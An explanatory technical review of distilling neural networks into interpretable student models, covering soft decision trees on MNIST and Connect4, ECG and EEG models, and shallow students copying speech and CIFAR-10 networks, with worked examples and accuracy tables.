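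## A decision tree trained on a digit recogniser

A single pixel means little on its own, unlike age or prior arrests. Frosst and Hinton (2017) nevertheless trained a decision tree to imitate an image network in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*. The network recognised handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of greyscale images with 784 pixels each (28 × 28). Frosst and Hinton wanted to replace its hard-to-follow layers of features with a short sequence of decisions made directly on the pixels.

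### The soft decision tree

An ordinary tree tests one input at each node. In a soft decision tree, each inner node is a logistic regression on all the inputs. Node i has one weight per pixel, which together form its filter w_i, and a bias b_i. It sends an image x to the right with probability

p_i(x) = σ( β(w_i · x + b_i) ),  where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and to the left with probability 1 − p_i(x). The constant β is an inverse temperature, and a larger β makes the choice more nearly yes-or-no. Each leaf ℓ holds a fixed set of class probabilities, Q^ℓ, whatever the image. The path probability P^ℓ(x) is the product of the branch probabilities on the way to that leaf.

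Suppose a tree with two levels of nodes sends an image left at the root with probability 0.4 and right with probability 0.6. The left node then sends it to its first leaf with probability 0.9, while the right node gives its two leaves equal probability. The four path probabilities are 0.36, 0.04, 0.30 and 0.30. Frosst and Hinton take the answer from the most probable leaf, which here is the first, even though the root gave the right side a higher probability. Averaging all the leaves, weighted by path probability, was marginally more accurate, but an explanation would have to include every filter in the tree.

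With T_k for the target probability of class k, the loss for one image is

loss(x) = −Σ_ℓ P^ℓ(x) Σ_k T_k log Q_k^ℓ

The loss is each leaf's cross-entropy with the target, weighted by the chance of reaching the leaf. The paper's printed formula also takes the logarithm of a negative number, which is undefined, but the description beside it matches this loss. For any given filters, the best Q^ℓ is the average target of the training images, weighted by their chance of reaching the leaf, so at least the leaves are easy to read.

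Gradient descent adjusts all the filters and leaves together, and it can get stuck. If a node sends nearly every image the same way, the slope of its logistic function is close to zero and the node stops learning. Frosst and Hinton therefore penalised nodes whose average split was far from even, and halved the penalty at each level down the tree.

A node also stops learning if both its branches lead to the same answer. Temel (2026) proved in *Four Ways to Grow a Classifier* that adding a level to a soft tree achieves nothing if each new pair of leaves starts identical and each new node splits its images evenly. On 8 × 8 pixel digit images, trees grown this way to a depth of four were 36.9% accurate, while trees trained at full depth from the start reached 92.5%.

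### Results on digits and letters

Frosst and Hinton's main MNIST tree had a depth of 8, with 255 filters and 256 leaves. They trained it on targets that combined the true labels with the network's probabilities. They also distilled an ensemble of networks into a tree of depth 9 on the Letter data set, which describes capital letters by 16 numerical attributes instead of pixels. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published accuracies.

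| | MNIST digits | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 784 pixels | 16 attributes |
| Tree trained on true labels | 94.45% | 78.0% |
| Distilled tree | 96.76% | 81.0% |
| Teacher | 99.21% | 95.9% |
| Share of the gap closed | 49% | 17% |
| Limits on agreement with teacher | 96.0–97.6% | 76.9–85.1% |

On MNIST, distillation closed about half of the accuracy gap between the tree and the network. The distilled tree still misclassified 324 of the 10,000 test digits, about four times as many as the network's 79.

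Frosst and Hinton point out that the lower nodes of a tree overfit because each receives only a small part of the training data. With 60,000 training digits, an average node on the lowest level receives fewer than 500 of them to fit 785 parameters. The extra information in soft labels partly makes up for this shortage.

The paper doesn't report fidelity, but the accuracies show that distillation increased it. The tree trained on true labels agreed with the network on at most 95.2% of test digits, and the distilled tree agreed on at least 96.0%. This agreement is still weak evidence that the distilled tree explains the network, because two models with these accuracies would agree on about 96.0% of digits even if their errors were independent. The 79 digits that the network misclassified are the most informative cases, but the accuracies are consistent with the tree copying all of those errors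 or none.

### Why the pixels lost less than the attributes

The Letter tree agreed with its teacher on at most 85.1% of cases, about 11 points below the minimum agreement for MNIST. How much a simple student loses therefore depends on more than whether its input is raw.

MNIST is unusually easy raw input. Its creators scaled the digits to a common size and centred them, so a given pixel means nearly the same thing in every image. For example, a pixel in the middle usually has ink in an 8 and none in a 0. This makes an MNIST pixel more like a named feature than a pixel in a photograph is, because objects vary in position and appearance from one photograph to another.

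Letter has 26 classes, while MNIST has 10. Each filter in the Letter tree has 17 adjustable numbers, compared with 785 in the MNIST tree. Although the Letter tree is one level deeper, it has far fewer parameters in total (about 22,000 versus about 203,000).

Some of the loss on Letter also came from the training method. In *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees*, Panda, Genest and Easwaran (2026) trained trees that, like Frosst and Hinton's, test weighted sums of all the inputs, but send each case down only one branch at each test. Without a teacher, these trees reached 89.2% accuracy on Letter, 8 points more than Frosst and Hinton's distilled tree. They were one level deeper, which doubles the number of leaves and may account for part of the improvement. They reached 95.0% on the training letters, so trees of this kind can represent most of the distinctions between letters.

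On MNIST, Panda and colleagues' trees reached 96.2% accuracy at the same depth as Frosst and Hinton's. That is well above the 94.45% of the soft tree trained on true labels and only slightly below the distilled tree. Better training can therefore provide much of the accuracy that distillation added, but a tree trained without a teacher is not a surrogate for any particular network.

### Testing one pixel at a time

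An ordinary tree uses simpler tests, such as whether one pixel is darker than a threshold. Liu and colleagues fitted such trees to the logits of an MNIST network with 99.25% accuracy. They also copied a network that predicted the outcome of Connect4, a two-player game played on a vertical grid of seven columns and six rows. The table compares each copy with the better of two ordinary trees trained on the true labels. Only one such tree is available for the last row.

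| Maximum depth | MNIST, true labels | MNIST, logits | Connect4, true labels | Connect4, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 68.5% | 71.2% | 68.4% | 69.4% |
| 8 | 80.1% | 81.3% | 67.5% | 70.7% |
| 10 | 84.5% | 86.6% | 70.4% | 73.4% |
| No limit | 87.4% | 88.3% | 77.6% | 79.1% |

Distillation helped at every depth, but only by one to three points. At depth 10, the tree distilled from the MNIST network could have agreed with it on at most 87.3% of digits. Liu and colleagues limited the trees to that depth because they considered deeper ones extremely hard for people to understand. Removing the limit raised accuracy by less than two points, so the depth limit was not the main problem.

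The main problem is that each test uses only one pixel. At depth 8, an ordinary tree examines at most eight of an image's 784 pixels, while every node of a soft tree uses all of them. That difference accounts for about 15 points of accuracy on MNIST. Soft routing matters much less, as Panda and colleagues' results show. On another set of digits, with 64 inputs, they compared depth-four trees that send each case down only one branch at each node. Accuracy was 93.3% when the tests used weighted sums of the inputs and 53.2% when they used single inputs.

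### Reading the filters

Frosst and Hinton explain a classification by listing the filters on the path to the chosen leaf and the direction taken at each. For the depth-8 tree, that means eight filters of 784 weights each, or 6,272 weights, plus eight biases. A ten-class logistic regression on the same pixels has 7,850 parameters, so explaining a single digit takes nearly as many numbers as specifying the whole regression.

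Displaying each filter as an image makes its weights easier to understand. The paper does this for a tree of depth four, with 15 filters, and marks the digits that remain likely at each branch. At the rightmost node of the lowest row, only 3 and 8 remain likely, and the filter responds to the two areas where extra ink would turn a 3 into an 8. This interpretation is convincing, and nobody could reach it from a list of the weights.

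It is also the only MNIST filter that Frosst and Hinton interpret, and its task is easy compared with that of filters nearer the root, which must separate whole groups of digits, whose shapes have less in common. The tree in the picture is smaller than the one that reached 96.76%, and the paper does not give the smaller tree's accuracy or state whether it was distilled. The paper also does not test whether people can use the filters to predict the tree's answers.

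The chosen path can also leave out much of the calculation. If an image follows the more likely branch with probability 0.9 at each of eight nodes, the path probability is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. The other leaves then hold more than half of the probability, but they aren't part of the explanation.

Soft trees are hard to read even when the inputs have names. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) compares two trees that balance a pole on a moving cart, using four measurements. The ordinary tree first tests whether the pole's velocity is at most −0.800. The soft tree first computes

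σ( −1.14s₀ − 0.30s₁ + 0.94s₂ + 0.11s₃ + 0.99 )

where s₀ to s₃ are the four measurements. As with the MNIST picture, the researchers drew a smaller soft tree than the one they evaluated, reducing its size from 7 to 4 so that it could fit in a diagram.

*Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in bridge maintenance. A soft tree was 90.4% accurate, compared with 57.1% for an ordinary tree and 97.8% for a network, but the study concludes that the soft tree, like the network, offers little or no interpretability. *Rectified Decision Trees* (2020) describes soft trees as closer to tree-shaped networks than to standard trees.

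Shamir (2025), in *Soft Decision Tree classifier*, is more optimistic and labels each node with the features that have the largest weights. Such labels can be useful for medical measurements, but for an image they would only be lists of pixel positions. They also leave out the smaller weights, which may matter in combination. Across seven clinical data sets, soft trees had an average AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.83 for ordinary trees and 0.88 for logistic regression. On these data, a single logistic regression would be easier to read and at least as accurate.

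### What the tree revealed about Connect4

Frosst and Hinton's soft tree for Connect4 had a depth of 8. It predicted the outcome of the game with 78.63% accuracy when trained on true outcomes and 80.60% when distilled from a neural network. Always predicting a win for the first player would be right about 66% of the time. They don't give the network's accuracy, so the limits on how often the tree and the network agree are unknown.

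The tree's first filter separated games with pieces near the edges of the board from games with pieces in the centre. Frosst and Hinton concluded that these two types of game develop differently enough for the tree to benefit from treating them separately. A reader can understand this split without following a whole path through the tree, because the filter forms a simple pattern on the board and each square always stands for the same position.

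But the training method partly explains why there are two types. The penalty for uneven splits is strongest at the root, so the first filter had to divide the games into two fairly equal groups whether or not the game has a natural division. The split between edges and centre is therefore more informative than the fact that there are two groups.

It is also unclear whether the division reflects anything about the network. A tree trained on the true outcomes might start with the same filter, and the paper does not compare the two trees. An analyst could check whether the network responds differently to the same local arrangement of pieces at the edge and in the centre.

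### Soft trees on harder images

A filter that detects ink in two particular places may fail if the digit moves a few pixels. In *Deep Trees for (Un)structured Data*, Bertsimas, Everest and colleagues (2024) addressed this by giving each node a small filter that slides across the image and can detect a pattern wherever it appears. They trained these trees without a teacher, so their results measure accuracy rather than fidelity.

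The new nodes had a clear advantage on Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). On CIFAR-10, trees with these nodes did much better than other tree methods but far worse than deep networks. Bertsimas and colleagues think the task needs several layers of sliding filters, each applied to the output of the one before. They acknowledge that even their single-layer nodes are harder to interpret than weighted sums of pixels.

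## Heart traces and other sensor signals

Sensor recordings lack the alignment that makes MNIST pixels comparable from one image to the next. A standard electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's voltage for ten seconds through 12 leads, each measuring it from a different direction. At 500 samples a second per lead, that makes 60,000 numbers. The recording starts at an arbitrary moment in the heartbeat, so the thousandth sample may fall on a peak in one patient and between beats in the next. Swapping the two arm electrodes also turns the lead I trace upside down, because lead I is the voltage at the left arm minus the voltage at the right arm.

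### Two samples that defeat a linear student

Suppose a trace is zero except for two neighbouring samples, each of which is +1 or −1. The pair is equally likely to start anywhere. In class A the two samples have the same sign, in class B they have opposite signs, and the overall sign is random. The classes are equally common. If a linear student has the intercept w₀ and gives the two samples weights a and b, the four possible traces at that position have these scores:

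| The two samples | Class | Linear student's score |
|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | A | w₀ + a + b |
| −1, −1 | A | w₀ − a − b |
| +1, −1 | B | w₀ + a − b |
| −1, +1 | B | w₀ − a + b |

Each sample averages zero in both classes. A person looking at the plotted traces would still tell the classes apart at once, and a network could too. Suppose the teacher is a network that classifies every trace correctly and returns the same probability p for a trace and its upside-down copy.

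The best logistic regression for these labels has zero weights. The slope of the cross-entropy loss for any weight w_j is the average of (q − p)x_j, where q is the student's probability and p is the teacher's. If all the weights and the intercept are zero, q is 0.5 for every trace. Since the traces x and −x are equally likely and have the same p, their contributions to the slope cancel. The slope for the intercept is the average of q − p, which is zero if the teacher's probabilities average 0.5, as they do for hard labels here. Because the loss is convex, a point where every slope is zero is the minimum.

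The student therefore outputs 0.5 for every input. With a finite sample, its weights differ from zero only by chance, and more teacher labels bring them closer to zero. Soft labels don't help, and neither does fitting the logits by least squares, which gives a linearity score of 0.

Other ways of choosing the weights can do better than chance, but no linear cut-off can exceed 75% accuracy. Classifying all four traces correctly would require positive scores for both class A traces and negative scores for both class B traces. But the two class A scores add up to 2w₀, and so do the two class B scores, and 2w₀ can't be both positive and negative. So at least one of the four traces is misclassified at every position. Weights that alternate between +1 and −1, with an intercept of 1, reach the 75% limit. Logistic regression does not choose them because the three correct traces are only 1 from the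 cut-off, while the wrong one is 3 beyond it.

A decision tree that tests one sample at a time has a different problem. If it never tests one of the two non-zero samples, reversing that sample's sign changes the class but not the leaf, so the tree is right half the time at that position. A tree of depth 8 has at most 255 tests, so in a trace of 5,000 samples it can test both members of the pair at no more than 254 of the 4,999 positions. This limits its accuracy to less than 53%.

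The linear student fails because the sign is random. If the first sample of the pair were always +1, the samples would sum to 2 in class A and 0 in class B, and a linear student could use that sum to tell the classes apart. The small tree fails because the position is random. If the position were fixed, a tree with two levels would be enough.

One computed feature removes both difficulties:

f = x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + … + x_{n−1}x_n

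This sum of products is +1 for every trace in class A and −1 for every trace in class B, because it doesn't change when the pair moves or turns upside down. A logistic regression with f as its only input separates the classes perfectly. Its one weight is easy to interpret, since f shows whether neighbouring samples share a sign.

A linear student can fail on real heart traces even if nobody swaps the electrodes. When recordings start at random moments, the average trace for any diagnosis has the same value at every sample. Analysts commonly subtract each lead's mean, which makes that value zero. If the teacher's answer doesn't depend on where the beats fall in the recording, the best logistic regression again gives every sample a weight of zero.

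### Measurements that doctors already use

Cardiologists read intervals and shapes rather than voltages at fixed times. In each beat, the P wave comes before the upper chambers contract, the QRS complex accompanies the contraction of the lower chambers, and the T wave marks their relaxation (Bender, Beinecke and colleagues, 2022, *Analysis of a Deep Learning Model for 12-Lead ECG Classification*).

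They also contrast left bundle branch block, a conduction fault, with atrial fibrillation. Bundle branch block makes the QRS complex unusually wide, which a doctor can see in a single beat. In atrial fibrillation, the P waves are missing and the gaps between beats are irregular, so a doctor needs several beats. Lining up single beats by their tallest peak would therefore solve the timing problem for bundle branch block, but it would discard the irregular gaps that reveal atrial fibrillation.

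ECG machines already calculate many such measurements. Hughes, Somani and colleagues (2024), in *Simple models vs. deep learning in detecting low ejection fraction*, tested how much accuracy a model loses by using them instead of the waveform. The models had to detect weak hearts, defined as those that pump out less than 35% of the blood in their main chamber with each beat. The researchers matched ultrasound scans to 40,994 ECGs from 28,949 patients and tested the models on 11,518 patients, of whom 1,119 had weak hearts.

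| Model | Input | Size | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Waveform | 159,153 parameters | 0.94 |
| Boosted trees | 555 measurements | 6,350 tests | 0.92 |
| Linear model | 555 measurements | 556 parameters | 0.90 |
| Boosted trees | 5 measurements | up to 300 tests | 0.88 |
| Logistic regression | 5 measurements | 6 parameters | 0.86 |

Among patients who had taken a standard blood test for heart failure, even the smallest model did slightly better than the test, with an AUC of 0.79 compared with 0.77.

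A clinician can read the logistic regression with five measurements. Its inputs are the heart rate, the width of the QRS complex, the depth of its lowest point, the height of the T wave in one lead, and the QT interval (from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave) corrected for heart rate. For a patient with a heart rate of 70, a corrected QT interval of 420 milliseconds, a T wave of −200 microvolts, a lowest QRS point of −1,000 microvolts and a QRS width of 100 milliseconds, the published weights give a risk of about 4%. Widening the QRS complex to 160 milliseconds raises the risk to about 13%, an effect that a clinician could not read from the weight on a single voltage sample.

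The simple models also generalised well to other populations, though the evidence is mixed. At a second US hospital, the AUCs of the network and the five-measurement regression both fell by 0.06, to 0.88 and 0.80. In UK Biobank, a study of mostly healthy volunteers, the network's AUC fell to 0.72 and the regression's only to 0.83. But only 96 of the 34,280 volunteers had the condition, and Hughes and colleagues suspect that the network did poorly there because the ECG machines processed the signals differently.

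How much the waveform adds to standard measurements depends on the diagnosis. *Development and validation of machine learning algorithms based on electrocardiograms* (Kalmady, Salimi and colleagues, 2024) compared a network that used the waveform with boosted trees that used measurements. Both models also received the patient's age and sex. The comparison covered 15 diagnoses and used 1.6 million ECGs from 244,077 patients in Alberta. The network's AUC was 0.052 higher on average. It was about 0.07 higher for the type of heart attack that raises the ST segment (the stretch between the QRS complex and the T wave), and 0.118 higher for a narrowed mitral valve. The two models did equally well on atrioventricular block, in which signals from the upper chambers reach the lower ones late or not at all. The waveform probably adds little there because standard measurements already include the delay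 between the chambers.

Kawakami, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *Web‐Based Application of Simplified Machine Learning for Detecting Reduced LVEF*, used numerical ECG parameters from 21,471 patients to build a web application for detecting weak hearts with a simple model.

All these simple models learned from diagnoses, not from a network's outputs, so they are not surrogates. The AUCs in Hughes and colleagues' study still imply that the waveform network and the five-measurement regression rank between 80% and 92% of patient pairs (one with a weak heart and one without) in the same order. Training a student to predict the network's outputs from the 555 measurements would show how much of the network's behaviour they can reproduce.

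### Direct copies of sensor networks

Few researchers have distilled an ECG, brain-wave or movement network into a simple student model. One obstacle is that a readable student needs named features, as *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) points out.

*MT-NAM* (Afzal, Cevher and Shoaran, 2025) comes closest to an ordinary distillation. Its teacher is an additive model that detects epileptic seizures from an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. A small neural network computes the curve for each input. The student replaces each of these networks with a small regression tree, which makes it about 100 times faster. The teacher detected 85.3% of one-second windows that contained a seizure, and the student's detection rate was about 2% lower.

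Both models use nine features computed from each second of signal in each of 23 channels, instead of raw voltages: the power in seven frequency bands, the variance, and the line length, which is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring samples. Turning the signal upside down changes none of these features, and shifting it slightly in time changes them little. Line length would also separate the two classes in the two-sample example, where it is at most 2 in class A and at least 3 in class B.

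A specialist could read any one of the student's curves, such as the one showing how the power in one frequency band at one electrode affects the score, but there are 207 of them. Copying the teacher was also unusually easy because it had no interactions, which the student would have missed. Afzal and colleagues wanted a model fast enough for wearable or implanted devices, not an explanation of an existing network.

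The most informative comparison for ECGs is in *Explaining deep learning for ECG using time-localized clusters* (Boubekki, Patlatzoglou and colleagues, 2025). They gave a random forest the raw signal and compared its answers with those of a network that assigns five diagnostic labels. The forest matched the network's answers with an AUC of only 0.57. The paper doesn't make clear whether they trained the forest on the network's predictions or only scored it against them, so this may not be a true distillation.

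The forest's agreement rate of 79% is equally poor, although it sounds much better. The published precision and recall imply that the network assigns a typical label to about a fifth of the traces, so a model that never assigned any label would also agree with the network about 79% of the time.

Movement sensors pose the same difficulty. In *Explainable Human Activity Recognition*, Kundu, Chen and colleagues (2026) review explanations for networks that recognise activities such as walking from accelerometers and similar devices. They note that the readings are noisy, strongly correlated and only indirectly related to the activities. The review includes tree surrogates, which often lose fine detail.

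Many researchers instead use LIME, which fits a small linear surrogate around a single prediction. LIME alters or masks parts of one recording, runs the altered versions through the network, and fits the surrogate to the results, giving more weight to the versions closest to the original. The surrogate's inputs are usually segments of the recording or computed features, so a reader at least knows which part of the signal each coefficient refers to. The surrogate does not describe how the network handles other recordings.

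Kundu and colleagues describe a study in which Bijalwan and colleagues applied LIME to a network that recognised seven activities with about 98.7% accuracy. The most influential inputs were the sensor's angles and time, while acceleration mattered less. The influence of time calls for caution, because the network may have learned when each activity took place in the recordings. Bijalwan and colleagues also found that the explanations varied between recordings, partly because the inputs were correlated.

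### Cutting the trace into parts

A different approach is to turn the trace into inputs that keep their meaning from patient to patient. Tison, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Automated and Interpretable Patient ECG Profiles for Disease Detection, Tracking, and Discovery*, trained a network to label every moment of a trace as part of a P wave, a QRS complex, a T wave or one of the stretches between them. A second model corrected impossible sequences of labels. They needed only 170 hand-labelled ECGs to train the system. Its measurements typically differed from those of the hospital's software by 0.6% for heart rate and 6% for the width of the QRS complex.

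They then described each patient with 725 numbers. Five are averages, such as the heart rate and the width of the QRS complex. The other 720 are voltages averaged over all the beats, with 20 for each of three parts of the beat in each of the 12 leads. Each voltage has a fixed place within a named part of the beat, so it no longer matters when the recording started.

Boosted trees that used these profiles had AUCs from 0.77 for a mitral valve disorder to 0.94 for high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs. A clinician can read every input and see which parts of the beat matter most, but not how the many trees combine them. The profiles also leave out variation between beats, though this omission matters less here because Tison and colleagues used only ECGs with a normal rhythm. The trees still depend on a neural network to find the named parts of the beat.

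Boubekki and colleagues use the network they want to explain to divide each ECG into parts. They record the activity of the network's last three blocks of layers at each moment and group moments with similar activity into 20 clusters, which turns each ECG into a sequence of coloured segments. A random forest that received only the proportion of the trace in each cluster agreed with the network on 93% of labels. Its AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.57 for the forest that read raw voltages.

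This large improvement shows that the 20 proportions retain much of what the network uses. It is less informative about how the network converts voltages into clusters, because the network itself performs that step.

A clinician can partly read the clusters. They have numbers instead of names, but many fall on a particular part of the beat, such as the start, peak or end of the T wave. The paper reviews three traces on which the network's answer differed from the recorded diagnosis:

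- The network and the forest both reported an abnormality in a trace labelled normal. A clinical review found signs of an old heart attack, so the label was wrong.
- The network was 99.9% sure of a heart attack in another trace labelled normal, while the forest agreed with the label. The reviewers found the network's answer reasonable, so the forest was a poor guide to the network in this case.
- Both models called a trace normal although its label was a conduction disorder. Only three beats in the ten seconds were abnormal, and the coloured segments picked them out.

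The coloured segments were useful in the third case even though both models missed the diagnosis. The second case is more worrying for anyone using the forest as a surrogate, because the forest failed to reproduce the network's confident and possibly important prediction.

Snyder and Vishwanath (2020), in *Interpretable Factorization for Neural Network ECG Models*, divide the network's function instead of the trace. They rewrite its later layers exactly as a combination of maximum and minimum operations on simpler component functions. For any given beat, the network's output equals the output of one component, so the components sort the beats into groups. A clinician can look at a composite picture of the beats in each group. The picture shows which beats belong together but not what the component calculates, because each component is itself a black box. The method avoids the timing problem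 by using single beats aligned at the peak, and the researchers removed recordings with atrial fibrillation.

Compressing a network's internal activity does not by itself make it readable. In *NeuroECG*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) predicted brain recovery after cardiac arrest in 412 patients. A network turned each ten-second stretch of heart trace into 1,024 numbers. The team combined these numbers across each patient's recording and compressed them to 64. Boosted trees then made the prediction from these 64 features and six clinical facts, such as age.

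The clinical facts alone gave an AUC of 0.769 and the combination gave 0.808, but with only 63 test patients the improvement could be due to chance. An analysis of the final model ranked compressed features 49, 32 and 25 as the most influential ECG inputs. Clinicians can't use that ranking because, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can yet link the compressed features to patterns in the waveform.

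### A separate linear model for each trace

One set of weights can't suit every trace, but a network can produce a new set for each one. Thambawita, Isaksen and colleagues (2026), in *ECG-IMN*, trained such a network. It reads a trace and returns one weight for every sample in every lead, plus an intercept. Its output is then

logit = Σ w(x)_{c,t} · x_{c,t} + b(x)

where c is the lead and t the time, and the notation w(x) and b(x) shows that the weights and intercept depend on the trace. At 500 samples a second, there are 60,000 weights per trace. Multiplying each weight by its voltage gives that sample's contribution to the logit, which the researchers display as a heat map over the trace.

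The researchers' model was slightly less accurate than an ordinary network on four tasks, each of which involved separating normal traces from those with one type of abnormality. For heart attacks, its AUC was 0.963 compared with the ordinary network's 0.970 at 100 samples a second, and 0.951 compared with 0.968 at 500. On the other three tasks, its AUC was lower by 0.003 to 0.005 at the lower rate and by 0.009 to 0.014 at the higher one.

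Because the linear equation produces the prediction, there is no separate surrogate and no loss of fidelity. But an exact equation for one trace can still leave the rule hidden. In the two-sample example, let each sample's weight be the sum of its two neighbours:

w_t = x_{t−1} + x_{t+1}

The score is then 2f, or +2 for class A and −2 for class B, so these weights classify every trace correctly. Each of the two non-zero samples contributes +1 in a class A trace and −1 in a class B trace. A heat map would mark the right two samples and the right class, but it wouldn't show that the classes differ in whether the two samples have the same sign.

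The weights also don't show how the score would change if the trace changed. For the pair (+1, +1), both non-zero samples have a weight of 1. If the second sample becomes −1, those same weights give a score of 0, but the model's actual score is −2 because it calculates new weights for the new trace.

The linear form also doesn't restrict what the network can compute. For any non-zero trace x and any logit z, the weights zx / Σx² reproduce z exactly, as do infinitely many others. Thambawita and colleagues penalise large weights during training, which narrows the choice but doesn't guarantee that the remaining weights have a medical meaning.

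A clinician can't read 60,000 weights, so the researchers add up the contributions within short windows, such as half a second. The resulting heat map shows which stretch of which lead raised or lowered the score, and a clinician can compare it with the waves there. However, the map changes with the window's length. Half a second covers half a beat at 60 beats per minute and a whole beat at 120, so the researchers plan to adjust the window to each patient's heart rate.

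Heat maps of heart traces also need testing. In *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis*, Wagner, Mehari and colleagues (2024) tested them against a known answer by training networks to predict the height of a particular wave in each lead. A good heat map should then mark that wave in that lead. Most of the methods they tried produced heat maps that were not concentrated on the right moment. These included Grad-CAM, a popular method that Kalmady and colleagues had used to say which waves mattered for each diagnosis. The exception was a simple map of how strongly the output responds to a small change in each sample.

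Averaging can make heat maps easier to read. Bender and colleagues scored every sample's influence on an existing network, then averaged the scores over aligned beats from 200 patients with each diagnosis. Visible P waves counted against atrial fibrillation, as a cardiologist would expect. Wagner and colleagues pooled the scores by lead and part of the beat and found good agreement with cardiologists' rules. From such summaries, a clinician can learn which waves the network relies on for a group of patients, but not the formula that combines them. Thambawita and colleagues have not yet compared their heat maps with regions that experts have marked.

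## Shallow copies of speech and photograph recognisers

A small neural network is a more flexible student than a logistic regression or a decision tree, because it can build its own features from a raw signal. It has millions of weights, so it is no easier to interpret than the network it copies, but it is still useful as a test. If it can't match a network that works on pixels, an interpretable student trained on the same pixels is unlikely to.

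### Convolution and pooling

Networks that recognise photographs usually contain convolutional layers. In an ordinary, fully connected layer, every unit has its own weight for every input. A convolutional layer instead slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and applies the same weights at every position. In the notation of *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (2026), the output at position (u, v) is

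Z(u, v) = Σ K(c, i, j) · X(c, u + i, v + j) + b

where X is the image, K is the filter, b is a constant, and the sum runs over the colour channels c and the positions i and j within the filter. A pooling layer then divides the outputs into small blocks, typically 2 × 2, and keeps only the largest value in each. A pattern that moves by one pixel therefore often gives the same result.

A 3 × 3 filter for colour images has 27 weights and a constant. A fully connected layer that produces the same number of outputs from a 32 × 32 pixel image has about 3.1 million weights. It also has to learn the same pattern separately at each of 1,024 positions, which is why *The Good, The Efficient and the Inductive Biases* (2024) estimates that fully connected layers need far more training examples.

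Convolution also solves the two-sample heart-trace problem, on which the best logistic regression did no better than guessing. Two filters are enough, one with weights (1, 1) and the other with weights (−1, −1), each with a constant of −1. The model sets negative outputs to zero and takes each filter's largest output over the whole trace. Wherever the pair falls in the trace, one filter gives 1 and the other gives 0 for class A, while both give 0 for class B.

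### Speech

In 2014, Ba and Caruana tested whether a network with a single hidden layer could be as accurate as a deep one. They used TIMIT, a standard set of speech recordings with 462 speakers for training and 24 for testing. The task is to identify individual speech sounds, or phones.

The network received measurements computed from the sound, not the raw sound itself. The researchers cut each recording into overlapping windows of 25 milliseconds and measured the energy in each of 40 frequency bands, plus the total energy. They added the rate of change of each of these 41 numbers, and the rate at which that rate was changing. The network received 15 neighbouring windows at a time, so it had 41 × 3 × 15 = 1,845 inputs.

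The teacher was an ensemble of nine convolutional networks. Its students had no convolution, and they learned by least squares on the teacher's logits.

| Model | Learned from | Parameters | Phone error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 8,000 units | True labels | 12 million | 23.1% |
| One hidden layer, 400,000 units | True labels | 180 million | 23.6% |
| Three hidden layers | True labels | 12 million | 21.9% |
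| One convolutional network | True labels | 13 million | 19.5% |
| Nine convolutional networks (teacher) | True labels | 125 million | 18.5% |
| One hidden layer, 8,000 units | Teacher | 12 million | 21.6% |
| One hidden layer, 400,000 units | Teacher | 180 million | 20.0% |

The smaller student did about as well as a three-layer network of the same size, and the larger one came within half a point of a single convolutional network. Without a teacher, the larger design had the worst result in the table. It made far fewer errors when trained on better labels, so the poor result must have been due to training and not to a lack of capacity.

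Training the larger student on the teacher's outputs instead of the true labels closed about 70% of the performance gap between them. Ba and Caruana attribute the remaining gap to a shortage of unlabelled speech, which forced them to reuse the teacher's 1.1 million training examples. In a further experiment, students of a fixed size kept improving as their teachers improved, so they had probably not reached the limit of their capacity.

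The comparison with deep networks is slightly unfair, because the students learned from nine networks while the deep networks were trained only on the true labels. It also measures only accuracy, and the study does not report how often a student agreed with its teacher. The usual limits on agreement can't be calculated from the phone error rate, because it counts missing and extra sounds as well as wrong ones.

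The frequency bands handled some of the variation that convolution handles in images. The energy in a band hardly depends on exactly when a sound starts within a window, and it stays the same if the waveform is turned upside down. The seizure detectors benefited from similar features. The speech result therefore shows that a shallow student can replace a deep network when people have already designed suitable inputs, but it provides little evidence about students that must start from the waveform.

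### Photographs

Ba and Caruana then tried CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Each photograph is 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers. In early experiments, networks without convolution did badly at any depth. A network with two hidden layers, trained on the true labels, was 42.2% accurate.

The researchers therefore gave their student one layer of convolution and pooling before its hidden layer. It reached 85.8% accuracy, against 89.0% for its teacher, an ensemble of four networks, and 78.2% for the same design trained on true labels. They attributed the difference from speech to CIFAR-10's raw pixels, which show objects from many angles and in many positions, whereas people had designed the TIMIT features.

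This left open whether a better teacher or more careful training could make convolution unnecessary. The student was also about 30 times the size of one of the deep networks, which may have made up for some of its missing layers. Urban, Geras, Caruana and colleagues addressed both points in *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?* (2016).

The researchers trained 129 deep networks, the best of which was 92.8% accurate, and combined 16 of them into a teacher that was 93.8% accurate. The teacher labelled a large set of training photographs that had been randomly mirrored, cropped and recoloured. All the students learned from these labels, and they had between 1 million and 31.6 million parameters. Because poor settings alone can make a student fail, an automatic search chose the learning rate, layer widths and other settings for each design.

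| Student | 1 million | 3.16 million | 10 million | 31.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No convolution, 1 hidden layer | 65.8% | 68.2% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| No convolution, 2 hidden layers | 66.2% | 70.9% | 73.4% | 74.3% |
| No convolution, 5 hidden layers | 66.4% | 70.0% | 71.4% | 71.5% |
| 1 convolutional layer | 84.5% | 86.3% | 87.3% | 87.7% |
| 2 convolutional layers | 87.9% | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.3% |
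| 4 convolutional layers | 91.3% | 91.8% | 92.6% | 92.6% |

The smallest student with one convolutional layer was 10 points more accurate than the best student without any, which had over 30 times as many parameters. The smallest student with two convolutional layers also slightly outperformed the largest with one. Without convolution, adding more than two or three hidden layers did not help.

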